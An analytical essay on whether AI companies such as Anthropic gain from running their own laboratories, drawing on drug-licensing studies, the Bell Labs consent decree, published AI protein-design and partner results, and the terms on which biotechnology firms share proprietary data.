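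Partnerships did not prevent this. More than 60% of the early-stage firms' drugs had a partner in phase 1, but the partnered drugs moved to phase 2 at much the same rate as the others. The study covers only one disease, and its groups are small enough that a few different decisions would noticeably change the percentages. Even so, it suggests another explanation for the effect of experience. Large companies may do well in phase 2 because they drop weak drugs after phase 1, not because they run better trials.

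*A Breath of Fresh Air?* (2009) accounted for selection by modelling how companies decide which compounds to advance, given their scientific promise and expected profit. It covered more than 3,000 projects from 1980 to 1994 and found no evidence of a lemons problem. How well it corrects for selection depends on the accuracy of the model's assumptions about those decisions.

*Firm Boundaries and Incentives* (Da Rin, Larson and Testoni, 2025) examines 3,802 projects at 42 of the world's largest drug makers between 2006 and 2020. Drugs the companies licensed from others had an overall success rate of 13.6%, compared with 5.3% for drugs from their own laboratories. The gap is not explained by companies buying drugs late in development, because most deals took place by the start of phase 2 and the study ignores any phase that began before the deal.

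Da Rin and colleagues then ran stricter tests, comparing similar drugs within the same company and year. Licensed drugs were still more likely to complete each phase, by 12 to 17 percentage points in phase 1, 6 to 8 in phase 2 and 11 to 18 in phase 3. The large company controlled development in both groups, so these tests compared drugs by where they came from. Danzon and colleagues instead studied whether having a partner helps in developing a drug.

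Part of the gap exists because companies chose more promising drugs to license. Around the time of the deal, industry analysts gave licensed drugs a better chance of approval than similar in-house drugs, although the analysts may have been more optimistic because a large company had just bought the licensed ones. Forecasts of peak sales were also 15% to 20% higher for licensed drugs. The advantage of licensed drugs tended to be greater at companies that spent a larger share of their sales on research, which fits the idea that a company needs its own researchers to choose good drugs to license.

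Contracts also protect licensed drugs. The buyer usually promises to make a reasonable effort to develop the drug, and the seller may sue if the buyer does not. Among 377 abandoned projects, in-house drugs were 15 to 19 percentage points more likely than licensed ones to have been dropped because the company's priorities had changed. An internal team has no such contract to enforce, which illustrates Grossman and Hart's point that an owner cannot credibly promise to leave a unit alone.

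How executives are paid also seems to matter. The share of companies that tied executives' pay to research goals, such as the number of drugs moved to the next phase, rose from 14% in 2000 to 69% in 2020. Hal Barron, then head of research at the drug maker GSK, said, "If you reward progression, you will get progression." Most of the phase 2 gap between licensed and in-house drugs came from companies with these schemes. The gap showed no clear trend before a company introduced a scheme and widened afterwards. The effect appeared in phase 2, where a project team is likely to know much more about a drug's weaknesses than its superiors do.

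This is the best evidence of the group, but companies chose when to introduce the schemes and may have changed other things at the same time. The sample also leaves out drugs that no large company wanted to license. The 13.6% success rate is for drugs that experienced buyers picked, and a drug maker that bought twice as many might have to accept worse ones.

### Laboratories in American manufacturing

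American industry shifted towards in-house research between 1921 and 1946. *The Boundaries of the U.S. Firm in R&D* (Mowery, 1995) uses national surveys to show that manufacturers' laboratories employed about 2,800 scientists and engineers in 1921 and 46,000 in 1946. Independent laboratories also grew, but their share of all research professionals fell from 15.2% to 6.9%. In 1956 the economist George Stigler nevertheless predicted that specialised laboratories would grow by selling research to many firms.

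Mowery's earlier work on the clients of three large contract laboratories in the 1930s helps explain this. The laboratories mostly did simple work, such as analysing materials. Companies that already had their own laboratories made up 43.6% of clients at the Battelle Institute, 51.8% at the Mellon Institute and 22.8% at Arthur D. Little, well above the share of such companies in industry as a whole. For complex projects, their share was 47% at Battelle and 69.6% at Arthur D. Little.

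Mowery concludes that a company needed its own researchers to pose a feasible problem, judge the contractor and use the results. Companies therefore used contract research more often to supplement their own research than to replace it, and those without a laboratory had trouble getting much from contractors. The evidence shows which companies hired contractors, but not how often the research succeeded.

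In-house laboratories also spent much of their time looking for outside inventions to buy. The chemical company Du Pont obtained many of its main pre-war innovations from outside and then developed them. AT&T's researchers helped the telephone company acquire the triode, an early electronic amplifier, from the independent inventor Lee De Forest.

After 1938, tougher enforcement of competition law made it harder for large companies to buy firms in related fields. Du Pont turned to its own laboratories for new products, hoping to repeat the success of nylon. Its research director argued in 1945 that the company could no longer rely so heavily on universities, because its competitors could now use university findings just as well. Du Pont's central laboratory earned an excellent scientific reputation but lost touch with the operating divisions, and the company's research became less productive.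 At the aluminium producer Alcoa, researchers lost contact with outside institutions, and even their scientific contributions declined.

These two cases suggest that in-house research works better when it helps a company find and use outside knowledge than when it replaces that knowledge. But they are only two companies, and both also faced stronger competitors after the war.

Large companies later cut back on science. In *The decline of science in corporate R&D*, Arora, Belenzon and Patacconi (2018) combined financial data on large American companies with their publications, patents and acquisitions between 1980 and 2006. Company scientists in a range of industries published less. The estimated value of scientific research fell, while the value of patents remained stable. The companies' patents continued to cite scientific papers at the same rate, so they still used science but left more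 of the research to others.

The decline was associated with globalisation and with companies narrowing their range of business. A narrower company has fewer uses for an unexpected discovery, so basic research would be less valuable to it, but the association does not prove that this caused the decline. Publication counts also miss research that companies keep secret, though Arora and colleagues think changes in publishing habits were probably not the main reason for the trend.

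### Bell Labs and the 1956 decree

Bell Labs, where researchers invented the transistor in 1947, is a famous example of what a rich company can achieve with its own scientists. It belonged to the Bell System, AT&T's telephone monopoly, which also made its own equipment. The American government sued Bell for shutting other manufacturers out of the equipment market. Under the 1956 consent decree that settled the case, Bell had to license all its existing patents without charge, including those unrelated to telephones.

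The decree makes it possible to estimate how much Bell's control of its patents had held back other inventors. *How Antitrust Enforcement Can Spur Innovation* (Watzinger, Fackler and colleagues, 2020) compares Bell's patents with matching patents from other owners, using citations in later patents to measure how much other inventors built on them. The 2017 version of the study estimated that the decree increased follow-on innovation by 17%, mainly from young and small companies.

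The increase lasted, but it occurred only outside telecommunications. Bell still ran most of the American telephone network and bought equipment from its own manufacturing arm, so a newcomer with a free patent licence had few potential customers there.

Patent citations are an imperfect measure of innovation, and free licences were not the only change. Mowery notes that AT&T decided after the decree to avoid commercial business outside telecommunications, which left microelectronics to others. Start-ups therefore gained access to the patents and lost a formidable competitor at the same time. The decree covered only patents that already existed, so the 17% estimate does not show how much research Bell would have done if it had expected from the start to give the results away.

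### What carries over to AI companies

The need for in-house expertise probably carries over best to AI companies, because it appears in both pre-war manufacturing and modern drug licensing. Even a company that sends most of its experiments to contractors needs that expertise.

The evidence on late-stage trials should also hold for now. Companies may choose better drug candidates with a better model, but patients still need time to respond to treatment and regulators still require large trials, so a drug maker's experience running them remains valuable.

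The success rates for licensed and in-house drugs are a poorer guide to early research with AI. It can take years to learn how good a drug is, while a partner can test a model in days on results the partner hasn't published, so a lemons problem is less likely. But models improve within months, so a partner that signs a five-year agreement cannot know which models it will be using at the end.

An AI company can apply the same model in many fields, so it can drop a weak project and move on to another. This makes it more like a mature drug maker than an early-stage firm. A spin-out with plenty of cash and only a few drugs is more like the firms that did worst in Guedj and Scharfstein's study. In either kind of company, paying scientists for the number of discoveries they announce gives them a reason to continue with weak ones, especially in biology, where mistakes can take years to emerge.

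A general model also resembles Bell's patents because it has uses in many markets that its owner does not serve. The Bell study suggests that outsiders, especially small companies, would gain most from access in those markets. AI companies already sell access to models, so others lose mainly from the models and discoveries that the companies hold back. This loss could be larger than in Bell's case, because anyone could read Bell's patents even before the decree, whereas an AI company can keep both a model and its experimental results secret.

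## Do an AI company's own experiments make its science faster or better?

In early research, an experiment may take only days, and the team uses its result to decide what to try next. Speed is one of Anthropic's reasons for having its own laboratory. Kauderer-Abrams told Reuters, in an interview carried by Geo News, that the company can do some things "much faster in our own hands". Several projects, some in-house and some with outside laboratories, now provide a rough test of that claim.

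### The feedback loop

The argument for in-house research rests on a loop in which a model designs something, a laboratory tests it and returns the result, and the model does better next time. If each cycle takes less time, the team can complete more cycles in a year. Anthropic says it aims to tighten such loops.

In the last step, the model can use the latest result to change the next design within a project, without any change to the model. The company can also use results accumulated over a longer period to train or evaluate a new version of the model.

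Speed matters a great deal within a project. A team that waits one week for each result completes 52 rounds of experiments a year, compared with about 17 for a team that waits three weeks. Delays matter less for training AI models, where complete records are more important than fast ones. New versions of a model come out months apart, so a result that arrives a week late will usually still be in time for the next one.

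Anthropic expects firsthand experience from its own drug programmes to help it build better models and tools for the whole industry, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic launches its own drug discovery programs to tackle diseases*. This is a stated aim, and a measured gain in a later model would be much stronger evidence. Anthropic also gets feedback from its collaborators, which suggests that it can learn from experiments in outside laboratories.

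### Where an outside laboratory loses time

Suppose a team wants to test a batch of proteins. The figures below are invented, but they show where the days can go.

| Step | Outside laboratory (days) | Own laboratory (days) |
|---|---|---|
| Design | 2 | 2 |
| Agreeing the protocol and price | 5 | 0 |
| Shipping | 2 | 0 |
| Waiting for a free slot | 7 | 2 |
| The experiment | 10 | 10 |
| Waiting for the report | 4 | 0 |
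| Analysis | 1 | 1 |
| **Total** | **31** | **15** |

With its own laboratory, the team completes about twice as many rounds. The 16 days it saves are the *d* in the break-even formula. But if the experiment takes 60 days, as a study in mice might, the total is 81 days with the outside laboratory and 65 in-house, so the same 16 days save only 20%. The team could also keep the outside laboratory and sign a standing contract that fixes prices in advance and requires immediate delivery of raw data. This would save nine of the 16 days.

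Anthropic's *How Claude is accelerating protein design and analytical chemistry* (2026) describes a real case in which a contract laboratory checked a compound's identity and purity with two standard instruments. A routine run takes two or three minutes on one and about ten minutes on the other, but the finished report arrived four days after the first measurement. Anthropic calls this delay fairly standard, since chemists analyse molecules one at a time and other work comes up in between.

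Anthropic gave the raw files to Claude Opus 5, a generally available model. Claude processed the data from the two instruments in 23 and 19 minutes and measured the purity at 96.4%, compared with the laboratory's 96.33%. It also proposed a follow-up test to identify which hydrogen atoms were attached to nitrogen or oxygen. The laboratory had independently run the same test three days after its first measurement, so part of the four days was spent on useful work.

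This was one routine sample, but it suggests a client can avoid much of the delay by asking for the raw files as soon as the instrument finishes. Owning the instrument would remove the wait for a slot and make it easier to run the follow-up test the same day.

Some of what scientists know is never written down. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026), an essay that draws on interviews with ten of the company's researchers and engineers, describes tacit knowledge as the craft that scientists develop through years of practice and failure, such as the ability to coax cells into growing. If a technician at a contract laboratory notices that a sample looks cloudy but doesn't mention it, the client may learn only that the protein did not bind, and blame the design when the sample was at fault. A technician who works alongside the designers is more likely to mention it.

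AI may make some of this craft easier to pass on. Google DeepMind points to "skills", short sets of written instructions that an AI agent follows to perform a task. A laboratory could send its partner a skill along with its data. But someone still has to understand what they are doing well enough to write it down, which is often hard with tacit knowledge.

### The protein-binder tests

Anthropic used outside laboratories for its largest published test of Claude's protein designs. Claude Mythos Preview and Claude Opus 4.8 designed proteins to bind to specific targets. Adaptyv Bio and Twist Bioscience made and tested 1,320 designs, of which 354 bound to their targets. Claude succeeded against 14 of the 15 targets with usable results. Measurements for a sixteenth were inconclusive because the target protein clumped together.

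| Set-up | Share of designs that bound |
|---|---|
| Opus 4.8, all targets in one 48-hour session | 22.6% |
| Mythos Preview, all targets in one 48-hour session | 26.7% |
| Mythos Preview, separate 24-hour sessions for each target | 35.1% |
| Typical design campaign, according to Anthropic | 10–15% |

The typical rate is only a rough comparison because it comes from a public database of designs by many teams for many targets. Adaptyv's earlier design competitions offer a better comparison because the target is the same. Against a protein called RBX1, 40% of Mythos Preview's designs worked in the single-target sessions, compared with 3.7% of the competition entries. But Claude had far more computing power than most designers can afford. Anthropic also notes that finding a strong binder is only the first step towards a drug.

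The models improved their designs through repeated rounds on the computer, using specialist programs that predict protein structures. Anthropic then sent the finished designs away for testing, so the models had no laboratory results from their own designs to learn from. The high success rates therefore show how good the models and programs are at design without quick feedback from a laboratory.

Although Anthropic outsourced the experiments, it still received results for both the 354 designs that worked and the 966 that did not, and it published all of the experimental data. The laboratories reported details that a list of successes would have left out. For example, none of the 90 designs against maltose-binding protein had confirmed binding, but one gave a weak signal that the laboratories could reproduce.

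The tests do support Anthropic on one point. Claude finished its designs in a day or two, but laboratory testing still takes weeks. If design and testing each used to take three weeks, cutting design to two days shortens the cycle from 42 days to 23, of which 21 are testing. Halving the testing time would then save more than ten days, compared with one day from halving the design time. As models get faster, an AI company therefore gains more from a fast laboratory, whether or not it owns the laboratory.

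For standard tests, an outside firm may also have more capacity. In September 2026, Anthropic announced that it and Adaptyv are sponsoring a protein design competition that offers laboratory tests for more than 5,000 designs. The two largest public collections of such designs contain about 5,700 in total.

### One employee and 11 laboratories

Mithril Medicine, a biotechnology company, relied more heavily on outside laboratories. According to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Buys One-Person Biotech to Prove Claude Can Make Drugs* (2026), its founder, Cody Tranbarger, was its only full-time employee. He used Claude to run experiments across 11 contract laboratories, and took a treatment for a form of muscular dystrophy from an idea to results in mice in under 18 months.

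The business reporter 龙 adds in *Anthropic全面杀入AI制药* that the first mouse results were positive and that Claude helped to coordinate the contracts, shipments and experiments. In Coase's theory, these coordination tasks make outside research slow and expensive. If software can do most of them, even a very small company can manage many suppliers.

Mithril's speed is hard to judge without a similar project for comparison. Anthropic also chose to buy this company and publicise its progress, so less successful users of the same method would be much harder to find. The next stage will be slower than the early work. Even if the treatment continues to do well, Anthropic expects it to be ready for human trials no earlier than the end of 2028, more than two years after the purchase.

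Anthropic announced the acquisition in October 2026, and Tranbarger now works there on the same treatments and on new programmes. Anthropic gained someone who knew how to run a drug programme with Claude and outside laboratories. This is some evidence that it is worth having people in-house who are expert in choosing and directing experiments, even when it is not worth having the equipment there.

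### Results from partners' laboratories

On the day it announced the Mithril purchase, Anthropic also published partnership results in *Early progress on accelerating drug development with Claude* (2026), which names six partners: BigHat Biosciences, Bristol Myers Squibb, Divergence Labs, Enveda, Generate Biomedicines and The Column Group. Bristol Myers Squibb is using Claude to plan clinical trials, and The Column Group is using it to assess possible drug targets. The other four had more specific results, and the table gives the reported figures.

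| Partner | What Claude helped with | What the partner measured | What remains open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generate | Redesigning part of the genetic instructions for an immune-cell therapy against solid tumours | One design was about 70% shorter; cells made about ten times as many receptors and killed tumour cells more efficiently | Whether the therapy works in patients |
| Divergence | About 35,000 antibody designs for a food-allergy drug, in roughly a month | Three candidates attached to the allergy antibody IgE; 20 stripped it from immune cells, three of them better than the current standard drug | Whether one drug can do both jobs safely |
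| BigHat | Improving drug candidates over about ten weeks and 1,010 variants | Binding more than ten times stronger; one candidate stable at temperatures 18°C higher; another clumped over 100 times more slowly | How far BigHat would have got without Claude |
| Enveda | Checking manufacturing documents and drafting regulatory ones | Review time fell from more than 25 hours to under three | Whether drugs reach patients sooner |

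BigHat's project is the most relevant to the in-house argument because it had a working feedback loop. The company combines AI with its own automated laboratory. Partway through the project, Claude and BigHat's researchers went back to the raw data, then changed how they scored the molecules and the plan for the remaining experiments. Mid-course changes like this are supposed to be difficult when the work is split between companies. It was probably easier here because BigHat had both the instruments and the scientists, and the AI company, as the outside party, needed only data and a connection.

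The figures from Divergence do not give a success rate, because the team may not have tested all 35,000 designs. The three antibodies that beat the standard drug are a more useful result than the number of designs, but they come from early screening.

By 龙's account, Generate's tenfold figure refers to the number of receptors on or in the immune cells, which is not the same as their ability to destroy a tumour. Udinmwen (2026), in *Anthropic’s Claude slashes pharmaceutical document review times by 89%*, summarises it as a tenfold boost in cell activity. The cells did kill tumour cells more efficiently in the laboratory, but 龙 does not say by how much. Six of Generate's scientists worked on the designs with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, so it is unclear how to divide the credit between them and the model.

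In February 2026, OpenAI and Ginkgo Bioworks, an American biotechnology company, reported an experiment in which GPT-5 designed tests for Ginkgo's automated laboratory. They aimed to make a protein more cheaply by using the machinery of cells without living cells. The model chose mixtures of ingredients, robots tested them, and the model used the measurements to plan the next round.

Over six rounds, the laboratory tested more than 36,000 mixtures. The best one cut the cost per gram of protein by 40% compared with the best published method. People still prepared and loaded materials and monitored the system, and the main result was for one easily measured protein. This kind of work suits robots because the reactions are small, quick and similar. Still, the project shows that an AI company can run successive rounds of experiments quickly in a laboratory it does not own. Google DeepMind's 31-day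 chemistry project with Molecule.one supports the same conclusion.

### The vault particle

The best-documented project from Anthropic's own laboratory is its work on the structure of prokaryotic vaults, which are protein capsules. The project took less than four months, according to 凤凰网's *Claude协助Anthropic首次解析原核Vault结构* (2026). Athukoralage, Yoon and four colleagues, all at Anthropic, described the work in a preprint, a paper released before peer review. *Prokaryotic homologs of the major vault protein form engineerable vault nanocapsules* lists eight proteins that form vaults, one more than press reports gave.

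The faster purification method was important because the team had 44 candidate proteins. Purifying them one after another would take 132 days at three days each, which is longer than the whole project, and 66 hours at 90 minutes each. A laboratory would normally process several at once, so the real saving was smaller, but the faster method made it practical to screen many proteins before choosing one to study in detail.

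The team chose L05, a protein from a virus that infects bacteria. Its vault is shorter and rounder than a human one and encloses about 25% more space. The final map of its structure took about a week.

The wall of a vault consists of repeated segments, usually seven in the proteins from bacteria and their relatives and nine in those from more complex cells. The researchers then added segments to L05, and the vaults became larger. Such vaults could be useful as containers of adjustable size, for example to carry other molecules.

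Transaction-cost theory implies that companies should do such open-ended work in-house, but it is impossible to tell from this project how much of its speed came from owning the laboratory. An outside laboratory could have tried the purification shortcut too, perhaps after a few days of discussion. A university group with the same model and its own microscope might have worked just as quickly.

It is even harder to say whether the science was better, because nobody yet knows what the particle or the laboratory's CRISPR-like enzyme system does. The protein binders and BigHat's molecules at least had a target to meet, so others can judge how well they met it.

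### Bottlenecks that are not in the laboratory

Another reason Anthropic runs drug programmes is to find out what slows them down. Udinmwen quotes the company's view that the best way to find and remove bottlenecks is to "get deeply involved in real drug programs". A software company that has never tried to develop a drug may well work on the wrong problem.

Enveda's results support this. Its manufacturing chemists had been spending up to 75% of their time on documents. In a test on 1,061 pages, Claude found all 11 problems that human reviewers had found and seven they had missed. It also drafted a regulatory document in four hours, which usually takes people about three months, though experts still need to check such drafts. A company interested only in proteins might never have looked for ways to save time on documents.

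However, Anthropic learned this from a partner's drug programme. Nobody can hide an in-house programme's problems from the company, whereas a partner decides which ones to share. But a partner's programme may be further along and closer to normal practice. A new programme that has only just reached mice would not have problems with manufacturing documents for years.

Anthropic says that many of the obstacles to faster drug development have more to do with policy and operations than with scientific ability. This limits how much a faster laboratory can help. Saving 16 days in each of 20 consecutive rounds of early research would save about ten and a half months. According to The Decoder, Vas Narasimhan, the chief executive of the drug maker Novartis and a member of Anthropic's board, thinks AI could cut development from 12 years to seven or eight, and that better safety predictions could double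 the success rate from 8% to 16%. Most of the four or five years saved would have to come from later stages of development.

### Fast results and correct results

A fast experimental loop helps only if its results are right. In 2023, researchers at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory presented the A-Lab, in which robots mixed and heated powders to make new inorganic materials. Software chose the recipes, interpreted X-ray measurements of the products and decided what to try next. Szymanski and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the system had made 41 of 58 target compounds in 17 days.

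Leeman and other chemists disputed almost all of this success in a 2024 paper in *PRX Energy*, concluding that the A-Lab had discovered no new materials. The predicted compounds had each kind of metal atom in its own fixed positions, but the critics argued that in about two-thirds of the claimed successes the metals were probably mixed at random, which would make the products versions of known materials. They also found serious errors in the automated analysis of the X-ray patterns.

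Gerbrand Ceder, who led the Berkeley project, accepted that a person could analyse the measurements better than the software, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could do. The robots made and measured the powders without much help. The dispute was about what they had made, and more experiments of the same kind would not have settled it, because the same software would have interpreted the results. In a feedback loop, if the software wrongly counts an experiment as a success, the error can spread because the system uses that result to plan the next experiment.

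This risk exists whoever owns the laboratory, but when the same company designs the experiment, runs it and judges the result, nobody else can notice the mistake early. Separate testing by Adaptyv and Twist took weeks and gave Anthropic a check on its designs that its own staff could not have provided. Google DeepMind's planned materials laboratory will face the same problem as the A-Lab. Its opening is still unconfirmed, so it has no results to compare.

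Google DeepMind argues in its July 2026 essay that checking ideas is becoming the main constraint on science. AI agents make hypotheses and designs easy to produce, but experiments are still slow and expensive. Automated laboratories help, but their robots cannot make cells grow faster, and DeepMind says the laboratories suit only some fields, are expensive and are still at an early stage.

José Penadés, a microbiologist at Imperial College London, asked Google's Co-Scientist agent about a problem his team had spent most of a decade solving. The team had not yet published its solution. Within two days the agent gave five possible explanations, ranking the correct one first. Penadés could recognise it as correct because his team had already done the experiments. Without those results, he would have had five plausible ideas to test.

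Gary Peltz of Stanford University was looking for existing drugs that might treat liver scarring. He chose two, and the AI agent Co-Scientist chose three. In tests on human liver cells, two of Co-Scientist's drugs worked and neither of his did. Five drugs are far too few to compare a scientist with an AI agent, but the tests quickly separated useful suggestions from useless ones.

If experiments are the scarce resource, an AI company has a reason to secure its own supply, so that it doesn't have to compete for a place in someone else's queue. It can also get more out of each experiment by testing better designs. At a success rate of 12.5%, the middle of the typical range for protein binders, 100 tests produce about 12 binders. At Mythos Preview's best rate, they produce 35. Without better designs, a company would have to run nearly three times as many tests to find that many.

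Google DeepMind wants governments to fund shared automated laboratories that researchers can book, because it expects that these will almost certainly cost more than any single company can afford. The company would benefit from this, since other people would pay to test the ideas that its agents produce. DeepMind itself has set up a wet laboratory inside the Francis Crick Institute, a biomedical research centre in London, and it also pays independent scientists to test ideas from Co-Scientist in their own laboratories. Having a laboratory inside a research institute lets a company control the experiments while its staff work among biologists who can tell them when something looks wrong.

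### What a fair comparison would need

Da Rin and colleagues compared matched in-house and partnered drug projects, but nobody appears to have published a similar comparison for AI projects. The projects described here had different goals, and companies chose which ones to publicise. Even complete records of how long each project took could mislead, because a sensible company sends standard tests to contractors and keeps the unpredictable work for itself. Its own laboratory might therefore look slow only because it had the harder problems.

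Anthropic could run a fair test because it uses both arrangements. It could randomly divide a batch of similar protein designs between its own laboratory and a contractor. Both would use the same model and be equally free to change the protocol. Anthropic would record the days spent on each step and the full cost, including its own laboratory's rent and salaries. A third laboratory could repeat a sample of the experiments, without knowing which laboratory produced the original results, to check whether the faster results were also correct.

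## Who will share proprietary data with an AI company, and on what terms?

Whether an AI company runs experiments itself or with a partner, it starts with far less data than drug makers, which have decades of proprietary data in unpublished experimental and clinical records. According to The Information's *Why Biotech and Banks Fear Handing Anthropic Their Data*, Anthropic and OpenAI need more data from industries such as biotechnology, finance and energy to develop superhuman AI in those fields, but many firms are wary of trusting them with it. Drug makers often let an AI company's model analyse their data, but several refuse to let the company train a model on it.

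### What public data leave out

Google DeepMind trained AlphaFold, its system for predicting protein structures, on a public archive that scientists had contributed to for decades. Few other parts of biology have such a complete public record. Journals prefer positive results, and companies have little reason to tell competitors which ideas failed.

This distorts what a model learns. Suppose chemists test 1,000 compounds and 50 work. If they publish 40 of the successes and only 10 of the failures, a model trained on the papers will learn from data with an 80% success rate, when the true rate is 5%. It will also have few examples of the compounds it should learn to avoid.

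Failed experiments can be useful for training. For a 2016 paper in *Nature*, Raccuglia and colleagues recovered failed reactions from old laboratory notebooks and used them, along with successful ones, to train a model that predicted which conditions would produce crystals. Its recommendations for new reactions worked 89% of the time, compared with 78% for the chemists' own judgement. The comparison does not show how much of the gain came from the failures, but the team could not have trained the model this way from published papers.

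Clinical trials are more visible than laboratory work because American law requires many of them to report results. But DeVito, Bacon and Goldacre found in *The Lancet* in 2020 that of 4,209 trials due to report, 41% had reported on time and 64% had reported at all. Public reports also usually contain summary tables, but a model that predicts who will respond to a drug needs individual patients' records. Companies that stop a project before human trials do not have to report anything.

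Samples linked to patients' medical records are even scarcer. A tumour sample is much more informative if researchers also know which treatment the patient received and what happened next. Collecting such samples requires hospitals, patients' consent and sometimes years of follow-up, and health-data law restricts what the owner can do with them.

Matt Truppo, who heads computational and AI strategy for research at the French drug maker Sanofi, says that AI "breaks down very quickly" without data to train on. He expects AI to shorten early drug discovery by 20% to 25% within two years, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026), a reprinted Reuters report. But he thinks it may take longer to extend the gains beyond the diseases for which Sanofi has the most proprietary data.

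Drug company executives have an interest in stressing the value of their data. Claude's protein binders did well without any drug company's private data, and when Anthropic announced its work with two research institutes in February 2026, it described the bottleneck as turning data into validated findings. Private data can still be valuable for some problems, because public data are good for predicting protein structures but much poorer for predicting whether a molecule will damage a patient's liver.

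### Processing, observing and training

A firm that "shares data" with an AI company, such as a drug maker with the results of 5,000 toxicity tests, may be giving any of three permissions.

Permission to **process** the data lets the AI company run its model on the results and return an analysis. The model does not change, so the next customer gets no benefit from the tests. Permission to **observe** lets the AI company's staff watch the drug maker's scientists at work. The staff may learn that the model misinterprets a certain kind of measurement, and then build a better tool without keeping any test results. Permission to **train** lets the company use the results to adjust the model's weights, the numbers that determine its answers. Later versions may then predict toxicity better for every customer, including the drug maker's competitors.

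Training is also the hardest to reverse. A company can delete a file or end a visit, but it cannot easily find and remove what a large model has learned from one dataset. The only sure method is to retrain the model without that dataset.

The standard business terms that the three largest American AI companies published in 2025 cover processing and training fairly clearly, but cover observation much less.

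| Company | Processing | Observing | Training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Allowed in order to provide the service; the customer keeps its rights to the inputs and owns the outputs | Safety checks, and use of feedback that the customer sends | Not on business customers' content, unless they opt in |
| OpenAI | Allowed in order to provide the service, obey the law and enforce its policies; the customer owns the outputs | Checks for misuse, with logs normally kept for up to 30 days | No use of business content to develop or improve services, unless the customer agrees |
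| Google Cloud | Allowed on the customer's instructions | Checks for misuse | No training or fine-tuning on customer data without the customer's permission or instruction |

OpenAI's promise not to use customer data to "develop or improve" its services covers more than a promise not to train on that data, because a company could also improve a product by testing it on the data. A drug maker that wants this broader protection should ask for a contract that rules out testing as well as training.

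These promises apply to business accounts. Google may use what people submit to the free version of its Gemini programming interface to improve its products, and it tells them not to submit confidential information. Since autumn 2025, Anthropic has trained on consumers' conversations if their settings allow it. A scientist who pastes results into a personal account may therefore let an AI company use them in ways the employer's contract doesn't allow. Even on a business account, pressing a feedback button can send the conversation to Anthropic, which may then train on it.

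An AI company also does not fully control what happens to a customer's data. In 2025 an American court hearing a copyright case ordered OpenAI to preserve many users' records it would otherwise have deleted. Firms can reduce this risk by negotiating for OpenAI to keep no logs, or by using a model through a cloud provider that does not pass their data to the model's developer. Claude Science can run its analyses on the customer's own computers, but the model still has to read any data it reasons about.

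Letting an AI company's engineers observe a drug maker's work usually requires a separate agreement, because it involves people as well as software. A confidentiality agreement can stop an engineer from copying files, but the engineer will still remember that a certain approach failed. Some technology companies ask for a "residuals" clause, which lets their staff use whatever they remember without notes. A biotechnology firm whose main secret is a short list of promising drug targets could give away almost everything by accepting that clause, because a short list is easy to remember.

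### Why biotechnology firms refuse

Late in 2026, The Information reported that the biotechnology firms Relation Therapeutics, Noetik and Kanvas Biosciences had refused to license data to Anthropic. Relation looks for drug targets in human tissue, Noetik trains models on tumour samples from patients, and Kanvas studies the microbes in the human body. All three have invested in data that an AI company could not download or quickly reproduce.

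Jake Taylor-King, Relation's co-founder, gave The Information several reasons for refusing, including that exclusive data are worth far more than data that others can also use. As an invented example, suppose a dataset gives its owner a 10% chance of finding a drug worth $1 billion, so the data are worth $100 million to the owner. An AI company then trains a model on the data and sells access to 20 competitors. If all 21 firms are equally likely to find the drug first, the owner's chance is worth only about $5 million. The owner would need at least $95 million from the licence to make up for the loss.

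The calculation changes if the data can lead to many drugs. The 20 competitors might use the model to study other diseases, at no cost to the owner, and the AI company could collect enough from them to pay the owner a good price. Exclusivity matters most when the data point to a few valuable targets and least when they are used to train a model in a general skill, such as predicting whether a molecule will dissolve.

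Two deals with 23andMe, a consumer genetic testing company, give a rough measure of what exclusivity is worth. In 2022 the British drug maker GSK paid it $50 million for one more year as its exclusive partner in finding drug targets. In 2023 GSK paid $20 million for a year of non-exclusive access to the data. The comparison is imperfect, because the exclusive deal included joint research and 23andMe was in worse financial shape by 2023. But the price difference fits Taylor-King's claim that a buyer will pay much more to keep others out.

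Taylor-King also argues that nobody can put a price on a dataset's effect on a model. This is a version of Arrow's problem that a buyer cannot judge information before having it, made harder because the effect depends on what else the model has learned. If datasets A and B would each raise a model's accuracy by 6 percentage points alone, but by only 7 together, whichever owner sells second adds only 1 point. A fair method is to average each dataset's contribution over both orders, which gives 3.5 points each. Ghorbani and Zou proposed this approach for training data in 2019, using a formula from game theory called the Shapley value.

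With two datasets, the method requires four versions of the model: one with neither dataset, one with each and one with both. With ten datasets, it requires 1,024. No company would train a frontier model that many times, so it would have to estimate the effect from smaller models, which may not benefit from the data in the same way. Someone would also have to decide how many dollars a percentage point is worth.

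Companies can agree on a price for data without measuring what each record adds to a model. In April 2025, Tempus, an American company that holds clinical and molecular records of cancer patients, announced agreements with the drug maker AstraZeneca and the biotechnology firm Pathos to build a large cancer model. The agreements included $200 million in fees to Tempus for data and model development. But Tempus licenses its data to many customers as a business, so it loses less from another license than Relation would.

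Taylor-King's remaining reason explains that difference. Most of the value of a biotechnology firm with no product on the market is in its data. Its investors are paying for the chance that it will find something in the data before anyone else does. If the firm licenses the data to an AI company for training, it gets a fee now but may find it harder to raise money or sell itself later. An established drug maker could survive such a mistake because it also has medicines to sell.

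This makes the refusals sensible, but it doesn't mean every small firm should refuse. A firm that is about to run out of money may gain more by licensing its data than by keeping data it can no longer afford to study. 1910 Genetics, an American company that uses AI to discover drugs, told The Information that it was open to offers.

### Large drug makers use the models but withhold training data

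Large drug makers can withstand losing some exclusivity, but Ya Libnan reports that Novo Nordisk and Sanofi do not supply proprietary data to frontier AI companies for training. Novo, the Danish maker of diabetes and obesity drugs, nevertheless signed up to use Claude in a collaboration announced in September 2026 (Jensen, 2026, *Novo looks to Anthropic’s AI models to ‘supercharge’ drug development*). The collaboration begins with a test of Claude Science on particular research tasks, and Novo also plans to use Anthropic's models to write software. The companies did not disclose financial terms.

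Novo can let Claude process its data without allowing Anthropic to train on it. Novo says AI has reduced the number of rounds of designing, making and testing new molecules from about eight to three, and the length of each round from eight weeks to four. If the rounds follow one another, the total falls from about 64 weeks to 12. Novo did not say which AI systems produced this gain, and its agreement with Anthropic was only two months old when it gave the figures. Still, the figures suggest that a drug maker can benefit from AI without helping to train another company's frontier model.

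Novo also has a reason to protect its data from a possible competitor. GSK's chief scientist already calls Anthropic a competitor, and a drug maker that supplied training data could help the AI company develop its own drugs as well as its software.

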